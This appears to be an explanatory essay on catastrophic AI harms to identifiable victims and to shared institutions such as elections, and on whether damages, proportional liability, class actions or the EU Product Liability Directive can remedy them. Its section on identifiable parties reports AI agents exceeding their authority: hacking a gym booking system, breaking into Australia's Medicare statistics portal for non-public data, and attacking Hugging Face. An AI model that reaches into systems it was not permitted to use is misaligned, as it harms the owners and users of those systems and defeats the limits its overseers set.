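# Catastrophic AI harms to identifiable parties and to shared institutions, and whether compensation can remedy them

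## Harm, catastrophe and remedy: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm in two ways. It could kill or ruin people whom a court can identify, and it could damage something a whole society shares, such as its elections, courts or public order. A hypothetical case, the hospital-and-register example, combines both. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) attacks a country's networks. The attack kills 2,000 hospital patients, destroys $20 billion of property and corrupts the national electoral register, the list of people who may vote, just before an election.

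The families of the dead and the owners of the property can each point to a loss of their own. Nobody can do the same for the damaged election, because it belongs to everyone, including citizens who never meant to vote. For each harm, we can ask who or what the attack harmed and whether anyone can remedy it. The property owners are easy to identify, and money can mostly compensate them. The victims who died are also easy to identify, but it is much harder to say what would remedy the loss. Both questions are hard to answer for the election.

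### What counts as a harm

Much later discussion of harm starts from Joel Feinberg's definition in *Harm to Others* (1984), which says that a harm is a setback to an interest. Feinberg explained in *Harm and Self-Interest* that a person has an interest, or stake, in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in things that people need whatever else they want, such as health and enough money to live on. Others are in a person's own long-term aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. Merely wanting something does not give a person an interest in it. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for a win, but he usually has nothing at stake if his team loses.

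This helps identify the victims of the hospital attack. On Feinberg's view, death harms the patients themselves by defeating the interests they had while alive. It also harms people whose own interests depend on the patients. A child may depend on a parent's wages, and a husband may care so deeply and steadily about his wife's welfare that it has become one of his own aims, so that harm to her is also harm to him. A stranger who cannot sleep after reading about the deaths is distressed, but his own interests are largely unaffected. The attack therefore harms many people besides the 2,000 patients, but it does not harm everyone in the country who is horrified by it, at least not in this way.

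Many writers add that a harm must be wrongful. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) distinguished harm as a setback from harm as a wrong, meaning a violation of someone's rights. He counted only cases with both when deciding what the state may punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* gives the example of a firm that goes out of business because a rival sells something better, where the owners may be miserable but nobody has wronged them.

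In a footnote to *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg remarked that the usual legal sense of harm requires an invasion of someone's interests, and that only human beings can invade interests, though an earthquake can defeat them. An AI agent acting on its own looks closer to the earthquake. The solution is probably to look for the people behind it, such as a developer who skipped a safety test or an operator who ignored an alarm, since Feinberg's later definition covers wrongful omissions as well as acts. But if everyone took proper care and the attack still killed 2,000 people, then on the strict definition nobody has harmed them. It seems better to use "harm" for the setback to interests alone, and to ask separately whether anyone did wrong.

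Critics have complained that Feinberg explained the unclear idea of harm by another unclear idea, that of a person's interests. These might consist of pleasure, getting what he wants, or having certain things that are good for him whether he wants them or not. The philosopher Joseph Raz instead defined harming someone as diminishing his prospects. This definition has difficulty accounting for brief pain, which can be severe without reducing a person's options. The choice of definition makes no difference for the hospital patients, because death ends both prospects and interests.

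The election example is harder, because both definitions start from a person. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) applies Feinberg's definition to AI but allows that society can have interests beyond those of its members. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg had already discussed a "public harm principle", under which the criminal law should prevent harm to society as well as to individuals. Whether harm to an institution is a separate kind of harm remains open to dispute.

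### How large a harm is, and what it falls on

A harm is catastrophic because of its size and institutional because of what it falls on. Institutional harm falls on a shared institution, which is a rule-governed practice that serves everyone and belongs to no one, or on public order, the general condition in which people obey the laws, authorities function and everyone can rely on both. Harm to identifiable parties instead falls on persons, firms or public bodies that a court can name and that can show a loss of their own.

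Harms to identifiable parties and harms to shared institutions can each be catastrophic or minor. The 2,000 deaths and the $20 billion of destroyed property are catastrophic harms to identifiable parties, and the corruption of a national register just before a vote is a catastrophic institutional harm. If a pharmacy's AI system printed the wrong dose on one label and put one patient in bed for a week, that would be a minor harm to an identifiable party. A minor institutional harm might occur if a lawyer filed a brief with a precedent that a chatbot made up, the judge cited it in a ruling, and the court corrected the text two days later. The court's records would have misstated the law for those two days, even if the outcome of the case did not change and neither side lost money.

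Whether a harm is institutional depends on what is harmed, not on how large the harm is. Suppose an AI billing system overcharges a million bank customers by $40 each. The aggregate harm, the sum of their losses, is $40 million, and it still consists of losses to customers whom the bank could list. Overcharging another million customers by the same amount would double the total, but the harm would still be to individual customers. Errors on that scale might also weaken people's trust in the banks, and that would be a separate, institutional harm.

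The reverse mistake is to treat every loss connected with an institution as institutional. If the electoral commission in the example spends $50 million on rebuilding the register, that is the commission's own loss. The commission is an identifiable public body with a budget, and it can claim the money back, but that claim would not cover the damage to the vote itself.

None of this depends on an exact threshold for catastrophic harm, because the hospital-and-register example is far above any reasonable threshold and the pharmacy label is far below it.

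### The remedies

Several of the relevant remedies belong to tort law, the part of private law under which an injured person sues whoever wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that, in countries whose law descends from English law, the injured person brings a tort case, whereas the state prosecutes a criminal one. The claimant also faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor does, and needs to show only that each element of the wrong is more probable than not.

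A person can suffer a harm and still have no legal claim. Courts protect people's bodies, property and reputations, but generally not their interest in being able to keep using things they rely on. If a careless lorry driver wrecks the only bridge into a village, the café on the far side may lose a month's trade, but its owner will usually have no case against the driver because she did not own the bridge. Many people who relied on the hospitals or the register in the example would be in the same position.

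Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay a claimant. They are usually compensation, a transfer meant to leave the claimant as well off as if the harm had not happened. For example, a driver who dents a parked car pays the owner the $1,800 repair cost. H2O's *Damages*, a chapter in an open-licence law casebook, divides compensatory damages into those for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost income, and those for losses without a price, such as pain. How far money can compensate for a death is a hard question.

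Punitive damages are money awarded beyond the claimant's loss, to punish or deter wrongdoing. A landlord who cuts off the heating in January to drive out a tenant might have to pay $600 for the tenant's hotel and another $5,000 for what he did. Such awards are very rare outside the United States. In *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*, Encarnacion (2022) points out that punishment and deterrence may explain why the landlord should pay the extra $5,000, but not why the tenant should get it instead of the state treasury. He answers by appealing to an ideal of resilience, which encourages victims to come out of a wrong better off than they were before it.

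Restitution is giving back what one took, as when a thief returns a bicycle. Restoration is returning a damaged thing to its earlier condition. If the bicycle comes back with a bent wheel, the owner has received restitution, but restoration also requires straightening the wheel. Paying the owner the price of the repair would be damages.

Disgorgement means making a wrongdoer give up the profits of the wrong, regardless of who lost by it. Suppose a man secretly rents out his neighbours' driveway for $400 while they are on holiday. The neighbours have lost nothing they would have noticed, but a court that ordered disgorgement would still take the $400 from him.

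A civil penalty is a sum that a wrongdoer pays to the government without being convicted of a crime. A restaurant that keeps raw chicken above the salads may have to pay the city $1,000, even if no diner fell ill. A diner who did fall ill gets none of that money and has to bring her own claim for compensation.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. For example, a court might order a householder to stop running a generator at night, without requiring any payment. Courts grant injunctions in a narrower range of cases than damages, but they can sometimes grant one before the harm occurs.

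### What a remedy is for

A legal remedy can serve three purposes: to compensate the victim, to deter future wrongs, and to declare that someone did wrong. Lawyers disagree about how much each purpose matters and whether courts should pursue all three. The second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law quoted in H2O, includes all three in some form and adds a fourth, discouraging people from taking revenge themselves. In *Damages*, the British judge Lord Scott accepts only compensation for loss and vindication of a violated right, and he rejects punishment as a legitimate purpose of damages.

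Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge whose book *The Common Law* (1881) shaped modern thinking about torts, came close to the opposite view. He argued that compensation could not be the purpose of the tort system, because lawsuits are such a bad way of delivering it. They are slow and expensive, and they compensate only victims whose injury a court can trace to a wrongdoer who can afford to pay. Insuring everyone against injury would be a cheaper way to get money to injured people. Holmes concluded that liability exists to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers.

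His argument about cost is strong, but it shows only that compensation cannot be the sole purpose of lawsuits. A court may still care about compensation among other things. New Zealand has in effect tried the alternative, by replacing negligence claims for personal injury with a public insurance scheme. Someone knocked down by a careless driver there can get help without proving anything against the driver. For the same reason, the payment is not a finding that the driver wronged her. Scott and Holmes disagree, roughly, about whether she loses anything important as a result.

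So a remedy can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. If a walker crosses a field against the owner's wishes but does no damage, a court may award the owner a dollar in nominal damages. The court thereby declares that the walker infringed the owner's right, but a dollar will hardly deter anyone. Most tort cases settle before trial, and a settlement can pay the victim in full while the defendant admits nothing. The $1,000 penalty may lead the restaurant to move the chicken to a lower shelf but do nothing for the diner who got sick.

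The same thing happens on a larger scale in the hospital-and-register example. Suppose a court finds the agent's developer liable for the whole $20 billion of property, but the developer has only $1 billion. The court has clearly declared the wrong, yet the owners recover five cents on the dollar. Or suppose a regulator imposes a civil penalty for the attack on the register and collects it in full within a week. Other developers might well become more careful, and citizens would have an official finding of fault. The register would still be wrong on polling day unless somebody had rebuilt it or postponed the vote.

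## Harm to identifiable parties

An Australian man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If so, the person removed is an unusually clear victim of AI, because the gym had their name, the lost place was theirs, and the booking records should show how they lost it.

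An identifiable party meets three conditions: someone can name it, it has suffered a loss of its own, and someone can trace that loss to a cause. A party can fail any one of these and still meet the other two. If a tourist loses cash to an AI-written scam and flies home without reporting it, his loss has a clear cause, but nobody knows who he is. A gym member who is angry that the gym was hacked, but was not harmed by the hack, can be named but has no loss. A woman whose cancer spread after an AI system misread her scan can be named and has suffered a loss, but she may never find out whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved her.

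AI makes it especially difficult to trace a harm to its cause. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses cases about cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools to examine what an expert would struggle to prove even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. The paper attributes the difficulty to four features of some AI systems: they learn correlations instead of causes, their workings are opaque, they behave unpredictably in new situations, and some keep learning while in use. Because of this continued learning, the robot an expert examines may no longer behave as it did when it caused the accident.

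A court can sometimes find fault without knowing what happened inside the AI system. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. This inference works when the behaviour is obviously wrong, but it is much less useful when each decision looks reasonable and the error appears only in the statistics.

### Large numbers and public bodies

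As with the million overcharged bank customers, the number of victims does not affect any of the tests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several large Australian data breaches, none of which it attributes to AI. The breach at the phone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers, about 40% of the population, and each could still have a loss of their own.

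The victim can also be a public body. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about it until 10 September. The agency's staff first looked at the email the following afternoon, then spent several days confirming the vulnerability and securing the system.

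Services Australia passes all three tests. It has a name, its staff had to do the extra work, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agent was the cause. The agency could in principle claim for that work, just as a private firm like the AI company Hugging Face could after OpenAI's agents attacked it.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also said that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patient records. On this evidence, the agency was the only clear victim of the breach. If the agent had opened patients' records, each patient might have had a complaint of their own. Australians may also trust Medicare less because of the breach, but that would be a harm to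 a shared institution.

### Victims who appear only in the statistics

In a hypothetical case, an AI tool decides which emergency patients a group of hospitals treats first. With a sound tool, 100 of the next 10,000 patients would die, but a flaw in this tool raises the number to 120. If that comparison is reliable and the flawed tool saved nobody who would have died with a sound one, the flaw killed 20 people, but nobody can say which 20 of the 120 they were.

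For each of the 120 families, the probability that the tool caused the death is 20/120, or one in six. An ordinary tort claim requires a probability above one half. So all 120 families lose, and the developer pays nothing for 20 deaths that its tool almost certainly caused.

Proportional liability would pay each claimant the full loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. Suppose an AI developer caused 20 of 120 deaths, but no one can tell which 20. If a court values each death at $3 million, each of the 120 families receives $500,000, and the developer pays $60 million in total, the value of 20 deaths. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed this approach for mass lawsuits over hazards such as toxic chemicals, where scientists may know that a chemical caused a fifth of the cancers in a town but not which ones.

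The ordinary rule can also make a developer pay too much. The table shows what happens as the flaw gets worse, if courts rely on the statistics alone.

| Total deaths | Deaths the tool caused | Probability for each family | Developer pays under the ordinary rule | Developer pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 16.7% | $0 | $60 million |
| 199 | 99 | 49.7% | $0 | $297 million |
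| 201 | 101 | 50.2% | $603 million | $303 million |

Between the last two rows, two more deaths raise the developer's payment from nothing to about twice the value of the harm. Proportional liability avoids this jump, so it gives the developer a much more sensible incentive to fix the flaw.

It works less well as compensation. Of the $60 million in the first row, $50 million goes to 100 families whose relatives would have died anyway. The other 20 families share $10 million, a sixth of what the developer owes them. Anyone who thinks damages exist to repair a wrong between two particular people has good reason to dislike this. The best reply is that all 120 families have equally strong evidence, and the alternatives are to pay none of them or to pay all of them in full.

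Courts have mostly been reluctant to award damages by probability in this way, but they have sometimes divided liability when the doubt was about which defendant caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, although she could not show which company had made the pills. Each company's share of the damages would depend on its share of the market.

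An expert could sometimes get better evidence by running the 120 patients' records through a sound tool to see who would have been treated sooner. But two equally good tools may give different results for the same patient, and some AI systems give different results when run twice on the same record. In those cases, there may be no fact about whether a sound tool would have led to earlier treatment.

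The 20 deaths are still harms to persons, because the people who died suffered the loss, not the hospital system or the public in general. A harm to a person does not become an institutional harm if it fails the tracing test because no court can match it to a name.

### People exposed to a risk

The other 9,880 patients survived. The flawed tool had raised each patient's chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points, and whether it harmed the survivors depends on the definition of harm. If harm is a setback to an interest, a patient who went home well seems unharmed, but if it is a loss of prospects, as Raz thought, it is easier to argue that the patient was worse off for a few hours. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defended a view of this second kind in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), arguing that exposing people to a risk harms them even if the risk never materializes.

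A court could put a price on the exposure itself. At $3 million per death, an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points is worth $6,000, and paying that to all 10,000 patients would cost $60 million. Proportional liability produces the same total, so a court that ordered both payments would charge the developer twice for the same 20 deaths. Paying the 120 families seems better because the money at least goes to people who have lost someone. The argument for paying at the time of exposure is stronger when an injury takes decades to appear and the developer may no longer exist by then.

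American federal courts generally require more than a risk of harm before they award damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's name-matching software had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for terrorists and other criminals on a government list. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims by the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses, but rejected those of another 6,332 whose misleading files had stayed with the agency.

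A risk can cause a loss even if the harm never happens. A customer who pays for fraud monitoring after a data breach has spent the money whether or not any fraud follows. A court may or may not make the company reimburse the customer.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

People not yet born pose a harder problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that chooses a cheap energy policy and buries its nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Their lives were still worth living, and none of them would have been born under a safer policy, because the choice of policy changed how people lived, and so who met whom and when they had children.

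A policy can affect who is born and later give some of those people a fatal disease. The victims can be identified, and a historian could trace the disease to the policy. But it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. This is called the non-identity problem. An AI system that changed where millions of people lived and worked would also affect who was born, and a flaw in it might kill some of those people decades later.

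Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have lived. This principle may explain why the community chose wrongly, but it gives no victim a claim to compensation. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, preserve the victim's claim by defining harm differently. On their view, causing someone to be in a bad state, such as dying painfully at forty, harms that person even if they would otherwise never have existed.

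Courts have faced a version of the problem in "wrongful life" cases, in which a disabled child argues that a doctor's negligence led to the child's birth. In *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982), the English Court of Appeal rejected such a claim, partly because it could not compare the child's life with non-existence. Most American courts have also rejected these claims, although California allows the child to recover the extra costs of living with the disability.

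The non-identity problem is probably narrower for AI than it first appears, because it concerns only the act on which the victim's existence depends. Suppose a developer releases a system in 2027, learns in 2060 that it is dangerous, and does nothing. A woman born in 2035 may owe her existence to the release but not to the developer's inaction in 2060, so that inaction can harm her in the ordinary way.

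### Class actions

Many identifiable victims have claims too small to be worth bringing. If an AI billing tool overcharges 50,000 customers by $300 each, and it costs $2 million to prove how the tool works, no sensible customer will sue alone. But together they have lost $15 million, and a class action lets one or a few of them sue on behalf of all, so the class pays for the expert evidence only once.

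American courts let people sue as a group only if their claims share common questions, and for most damages claims those questions must matter more than the individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion, largely because many managers had made the decisions. If Walmart had used a single algorithm for those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias and had a much better argument that they shared a common question.

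Defendants can still dispute how much the algorithm determined their decisions. Tenants have sued landlords who used the same RealPage software to set rents. The landlords reply that the software only recommended rents and that each of them chose its own.

AI can also turn what would have been one shared claim into many separate ones. When a bank misleads customers in a printed brochure, they all read the same promise, but its chatbot has a different conversation with each customer. Developers often build some randomness into the answers, so two customers with the same savings may get different advice. A court might then have to read every conversation to find out who was deceived.

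Claimants can reduce this difficulty by suing over something the company did to everybody. In a copyright case, a court can usually decide for a whole class whether a developer trained its model on their books more easily than whether a particular answer copied too much of one. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bans in hiring. On this theory, every applicant who took the interview had the same claim, regardless of their score.

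Sometimes, too, the causal link exists only for the group. A company might train a model on 100,000 obscure novels without permission. Removing any one novel would make no difference to the model, so no single author can show that the company profited from her book, but removing all of them might leave the company with nothing to sell. Ordinary class actions do not solve this problem, because they combine claims that the members already have. Lawmakers or courts would need to recognise a claim that belongs to the group.

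### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, protects identifiable parties by making manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product. Member states have to implement it in their own laws, and it applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* set that date, which is one day earlier than in the original text.

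The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law, American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

Under Article 5 of the directive, any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product has a right to compensation. Firms and public bodies have no such right of their own. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim, and a representative can sue on behalf of several people where the law allows it.

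Article 6 limits the damage that counts to three types:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Compensation covers the financial losses that follow from such damage and, as far as national law allows, non-financial losses such as pain. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as adopted, clarify that compensation does not cover data used even partly for work, but does cover property used partly for work. If a faulty AI assistant ruins a freelance designer's only laptop and wipes the files on it, she can claim for the laptop but not for her client files.

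The recitals also explain that pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage to property), privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Leaking data does not destroy it, so the Optus customers would have no claim under this directive for the exposure of their details. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI tool would have no claim under it either. Both might have claims under other laws, such as data protection or discrimination law, which the directive leaves in place. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

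Article 10 makes tracing easier. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The European Union adds in a recital that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to establish this difficulty. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

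It is less clear that this helps the 120 families, because each death had only a one-in-six chance of being the tool's fault, and it would be odd to call that likely. They might do better with another rule in Article 10, which presumes the causal link when a product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. The developer would then try to rebut each claim by arguing that five in six of the patients would have died anyway. The directive has no rule for paying each family a sixth of its damages, so if the rebuttal succeeded, every family would again receive nothing, and if it failed, the developer would owe compensation for all 120 deaths.

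Time limits exclude most distant victims too. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless the victim has already started proceedings. Substantially modifying the product starts a new period.

If the agent in the hospital-and-register example were a defective commercial product, the directive would cover the patients' deaths, and relatives could claim for their own losses where national law allows it. People could also claim for a ruined car or home computer. But the hospitals could not use the directive to recover the cost of their scanners, nor could other firms use it to claim for their part of the $20 billion of property. They would have to rely on contracts or other national laws. The electoral commission could not use the directive to claim the $50 million it spent on rebuilding the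 register, because the commission is not a natural person.

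## Harm to shared institutions and public order

If the electoral commission got its $50 million back, it could pay for the new register, but the country still would not know who should have won the election. The commission is an institution in the sense of an organisation with staff, offices and servers. Elections are an institution in the sense of a practice, in which people vote under agreed rules, officials count the votes and the losers accept the result. Only damage to the practice counts as institutional harm. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) draws a similar distinction and keeps the word "institution" for the shared norms, so that medicine is an institution but a hospital is an organisation.

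An election commission and the election it runs can be harmed separately. If a fire destroys the commission's servers in March, but the staff restore everything from backups and the vote goes ahead in November, the commission has lost equipment but the election is unharmed. Now suppose the commission counts every vote correctly, but an AI-generated video of officials burning ballots convinces the losing side that the count was a fraud, and the defeated president refuses to leave office. The election has then failed to settle who governs, even though the commission has lost no property.

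In December 2000, Al Gore conceded the American presidential election to George W. Bush after the Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida. Gore said he strongly disagreed with the court's decision but accepted it. Elections work partly because losing candidates accept outcomes they disagree with, and no commission controls whether they will.

Public order similarly depends on people's conduct as well as on police equipment such as cars and radios. A shopkeeper who leaves her stock behind a window overnight relies on passers-by not to break it, and on someone responding if one does.

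### Public goods and aggregate harm

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A flood wall is an example, because it protects every house behind it. Suppose an AI system opens a gate in the wall at high tide, and the water does $50,000 of damage to each of 3,000 houses. The wall is a public good, but the result is $150 million of aggregate harm, and an insurer could list every householder who suffered it.

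Shared institutions do not always fit the economist's definition of a public good. A court can charge fees and turn people away, and it makes other parties wait while it hears a case. The important difference is that a shared institution consists of people following rules. Unlike a sea wall, which would still hold back the sea if everyone forgot its purpose, elections would not exist if everyone forgot what a vote was.

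Aggregate harm, such as the harm to the overcharged bank customers, also increases with the number of victims. But the corrupted register would have damaged the election just as much if one citizen had emigrated before the vote. A larger country may have more at stake in its elections, but nobody can calculate the damage by multiplying a loss per voter by the number of voters.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

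Smuha distinguishes three types of AI harm. Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person. Collective, or aggregate, harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm sets back an interest that society holds as a whole, beyond the sum of its members' interests.

Her first example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A man whom the police stop because of a false match suffers individual harm, and he and others like him suffer collective harm as a group. But everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens as equals. In her second example, a campaign uses personal data to manipulate voters, as in the scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. The manipulation affects the people who see the messages and everyone who has to live with the election result. In the third, officials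 use AI to allocate welfare benefits or detect tax fraud but cannot tell whether the system has applied the law correctly. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit suffers individual harm, and the rule of law becomes weaker even for people who never deal with that office.

Smuha finds several features that these cases share:

- The interest at stake is different from the interest of any person whom the system affects directly.
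- The harm often appears long after people start using the system, which makes its cause harder to prove.
- It usually accumulates through repeated or widespread use, rather than following from one decision.
- Many people contribute to it: those who build the system's components, those who run it within an organisation, and the many organisations that use similar systems.
- It fits individual rights poorly, because often no single right corresponds to what society has lost.

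Delay, accumulation and many contributors cannot be part of the definition, though. In the hospital-and-register example, a single agent corrupts the register in one attack, and the effects appear within days. The example still involves a separate interest and a poor fit with individual rights. A woman the agent removed from the register could complain that she lost her vote. A man who voted without difficulty has no such complaint, but he too has to live under a government that may have lost the election.

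Smuha describes three further problems that stop individuals from protecting society by protecting themselves. Suppose a city's AI system underpays a tenant's housing benefit by $15 a month. The knowledge-gap problem is that she sees only the total, so she doesn't know anything is wrong. The threshold problem is that even if she finds out, she won't hire a lawyer over $180 a year. The egocentrism problem arises if the city offers faster payments to tenants who consent to automated decisions, and she accepts because the offer is good for her. Her consent may also make it harder for anyone else to object on her behalf. A class action could help with the threshold problem, but it does much less about the other two. Smuha therefore wants public oversight like that in environmental law.

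The types of harm are easy to mix up, as a real benefits system shows. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes Bill Baine, an American who went months without unemployment benefits because the identity-checking software ID.me did not recognise his face. The number of people receiving these benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Some of those who lost benefits were presumably fraudsters, but nobody knows how many were honest claimants like Baine.

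Thomas and Bartolo count the hours people spent on hold as a societal harm. But each caller lost their own time, so this looks like aggregate harm, even if no caller would sue over it. The loss of trust in public services, which Thomas and Bartolo also mention, is a much better candidate for institutional harm.

### The irreducibility argument

Smuha mostly relies on examples to show that societal harm is separate. Philosophers have offered materials for a more general argument, which goes roughly as follows:

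1. Some goods consist of many people following shared rules and understanding them in common.
2. Nobody can have a share of such a good independently of everyone else.
3. If nobody has an independent share, damage to the good is not a sum of losses to independent shares.
4. Aggregate harm is a sum of losses that each party suffers independently.
5. Therefore, damage to such a good is not aggregate harm.

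The first premise comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's *Irreducibly Social Goods*, which criticises the view that a situation's value consists entirely of how well off each individual is. Taylor pointed out that many valuable acts are possible only against a shared background, as a sentence has meaning only within a language. Some goods also depend on people having a shared understanding of them. For example, two colleagues who each secretly like the other are not yet friends. Elections seem to be a good of this sort. A cross on paper is a vote only because other people treat it as one, and part of the value of voting is that citizens recognise one another as having an equal say.

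Joseph Raz's discussion of collective goods in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) supports the second premise. One of his examples is living in a tolerant society. Nobody can give the benefits of tolerance only to chosen individuals, because the benefits depend on how people in general behave. The flood wall, by contrast, protects everyone only because protecting each house separately is impractical. A householder who could raise her own house on stilts would get the same benefit without the wall. An honest national election is more like tolerance, because a voter cannot arrange one for himself.

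Critics should dispute the third premise. People can lose when a thing is destroyed even if they never had a separate share of it. The argument therefore shows only that individuals' losses from institutional harm do not come in independent amounts that someone could add up, not that individuals are unharmed.

Accumulative harm is often part of this discussion, but a harm can have thousands of contributors and still be entirely a harm to persons. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg considered pollution, where the smoke from one factory may be harmless but the smoke from all of them together makes people ill. Andrew Kernohan, whose 1993 paper on accumulative harms Smuha cites, described such a harm as one done by a group, not to a group. The people made ill are still identifiable victims, at least in principle.

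Accumulation does explain how an institution can fail when nobody has done anything very bad. The court in the earlier example corrected an invented precedent within two days. If 10,000 lawyers each filed one brief a year that cited an invented precedent, every court might correct its own texts just as quickly. But judges would have to stop relying on any citation they had not checked themselves, and people without lawyers would find it much harder to learn what the law was.

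### Objections

Many people will reply that only persons have interests. A country has no feelings or plans, and people who talk about what is good for "society" usually mean what is good for its members. If a disease killed everyone, the loss of elections would be bad for nobody. Everything valuable about elections seems to be valuable for someone, since elections let people remove bad governments without violence and give each citizen a status as an equal. On this view, all harm to institutions is harm to a very large number of persons, rather than a separate kind of harm.

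This is probably right about why institutional harm is bad. Raz too thought that the value of anything ultimately depends on its contribution to human life. But it does not follow that institutional harm is aggregate harm. The corrupted register sets back every citizen's interest through the same fact, and nobody can remove the setback for one citizen without removing it for the rest. Smuha's phrase about the interests of society may be misleading, but someone who rejects it can still accept the distinction.

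Critics also suspect double counting. Suppose each of a million citizens would pay $20 to keep elections honest. An analyst who estimates their loss at $20 million and then adds another $20 million for "damage to democracy" has probably counted the same thing twice. Similarly, if investors leave a country because its courts no longer work, an analyst who counts the workers' lost wages should not add a further sum for the courts' failure to protect those wages.

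One way to check for institutional harm is to imagine that every loss to a particular party has been made good, and then ask whether anything is still wrong. If the bank refunds every customer it overcharged, and nobody's confidence in banks has changed, no harm remains. In the hospital-and-register example, suppose that courts could somehow make good the loss of every identifiable party, including everyone the agent removed from the register. The institutional harm would remain, because nobody could show that the voters had chosen the country's government.

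Sometimes the check reveals no further harm. If a faulty AI system delays a land registry by a month and the state compensates every buyer for the delay, there may be no further harm to property law. The double-counting objection is strong in such cases, where an institution matters only because of the separate benefits it provides to each person.

Another objection is that some institutions deserve no protection. Apartheid South Africa kept a population register that classified people by race, which helped determine where they could live and whether they could vote for parliament. Destroying that register in 1970 would have damaged the apartheid system, and it is hard to see why anyone but its supporters should regret that.

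One reply is that a setback to interests can be justified and still be a harm. Another is that a shared institution has to serve everyone, and the race register plainly did not. But few real institutions are so easy to classify. The same South African state had courts that tried ordinary murders, and their general collapse might have hurt the people whom apartheid oppressed most. It seems better to judge each practice separately than to ask whether a whole state deserves protection.

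Governments can also abuse the idea of societal harm. Thomas and Bartolo note the worry that officials will call disinformation a societal harm in order to silence dissent. For this reason, trust is a poor measure of harm. If journalists report that a judge takes bribes, public confidence in the courts will fall, even though the judge did the damage and the reporting may help repair it.

Changing an institution does not always damage it. British voters used to declare their choice in public, so a landlord could check how his tenants had voted. The secret ballot, which Britain adopted in 1872, changed elections a great deal, mostly for the better.

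The law professor Andrew Perlman has made a version of this objection to Hartzog and Silbey, who think that AI is likely to destroy civic institutions. In the abstract of his reply, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he suspects that they are comparing AI with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to be. Actual courts are often already slow and opaque, and AI might improve some of them.

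An institution's performance with an AI system should be compared with how it would have worked without one, and accuracy is only part of that comparison. Suppose judges get 10 in every 100 tenancy cases wrong and appeals correct 6 of those errors, leaving 4. An AI system gets only 6 in 100 wrong, but nobody can find out why it decided as it did, so appeals correct none of them. The system is more accurate at first but leaves more tenants with the wrong result. Lawyers and judges also lose the means to notice that a rule is working badly and change it. An institution is damaged, rather than just changed, if it becomes worse at what people rely on it for or if they lose the ability to correct it.

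### How AI might weaken institutions

Hartzog and Silbey argue that an organisation loses expertise when it gives an AI system work that its staff used to do, whether the system does it well or badly. If the system does the work well, the staff lose practice and new recruits never learn to do it. If it does the work badly, somebody has to find and repair the mistakes.
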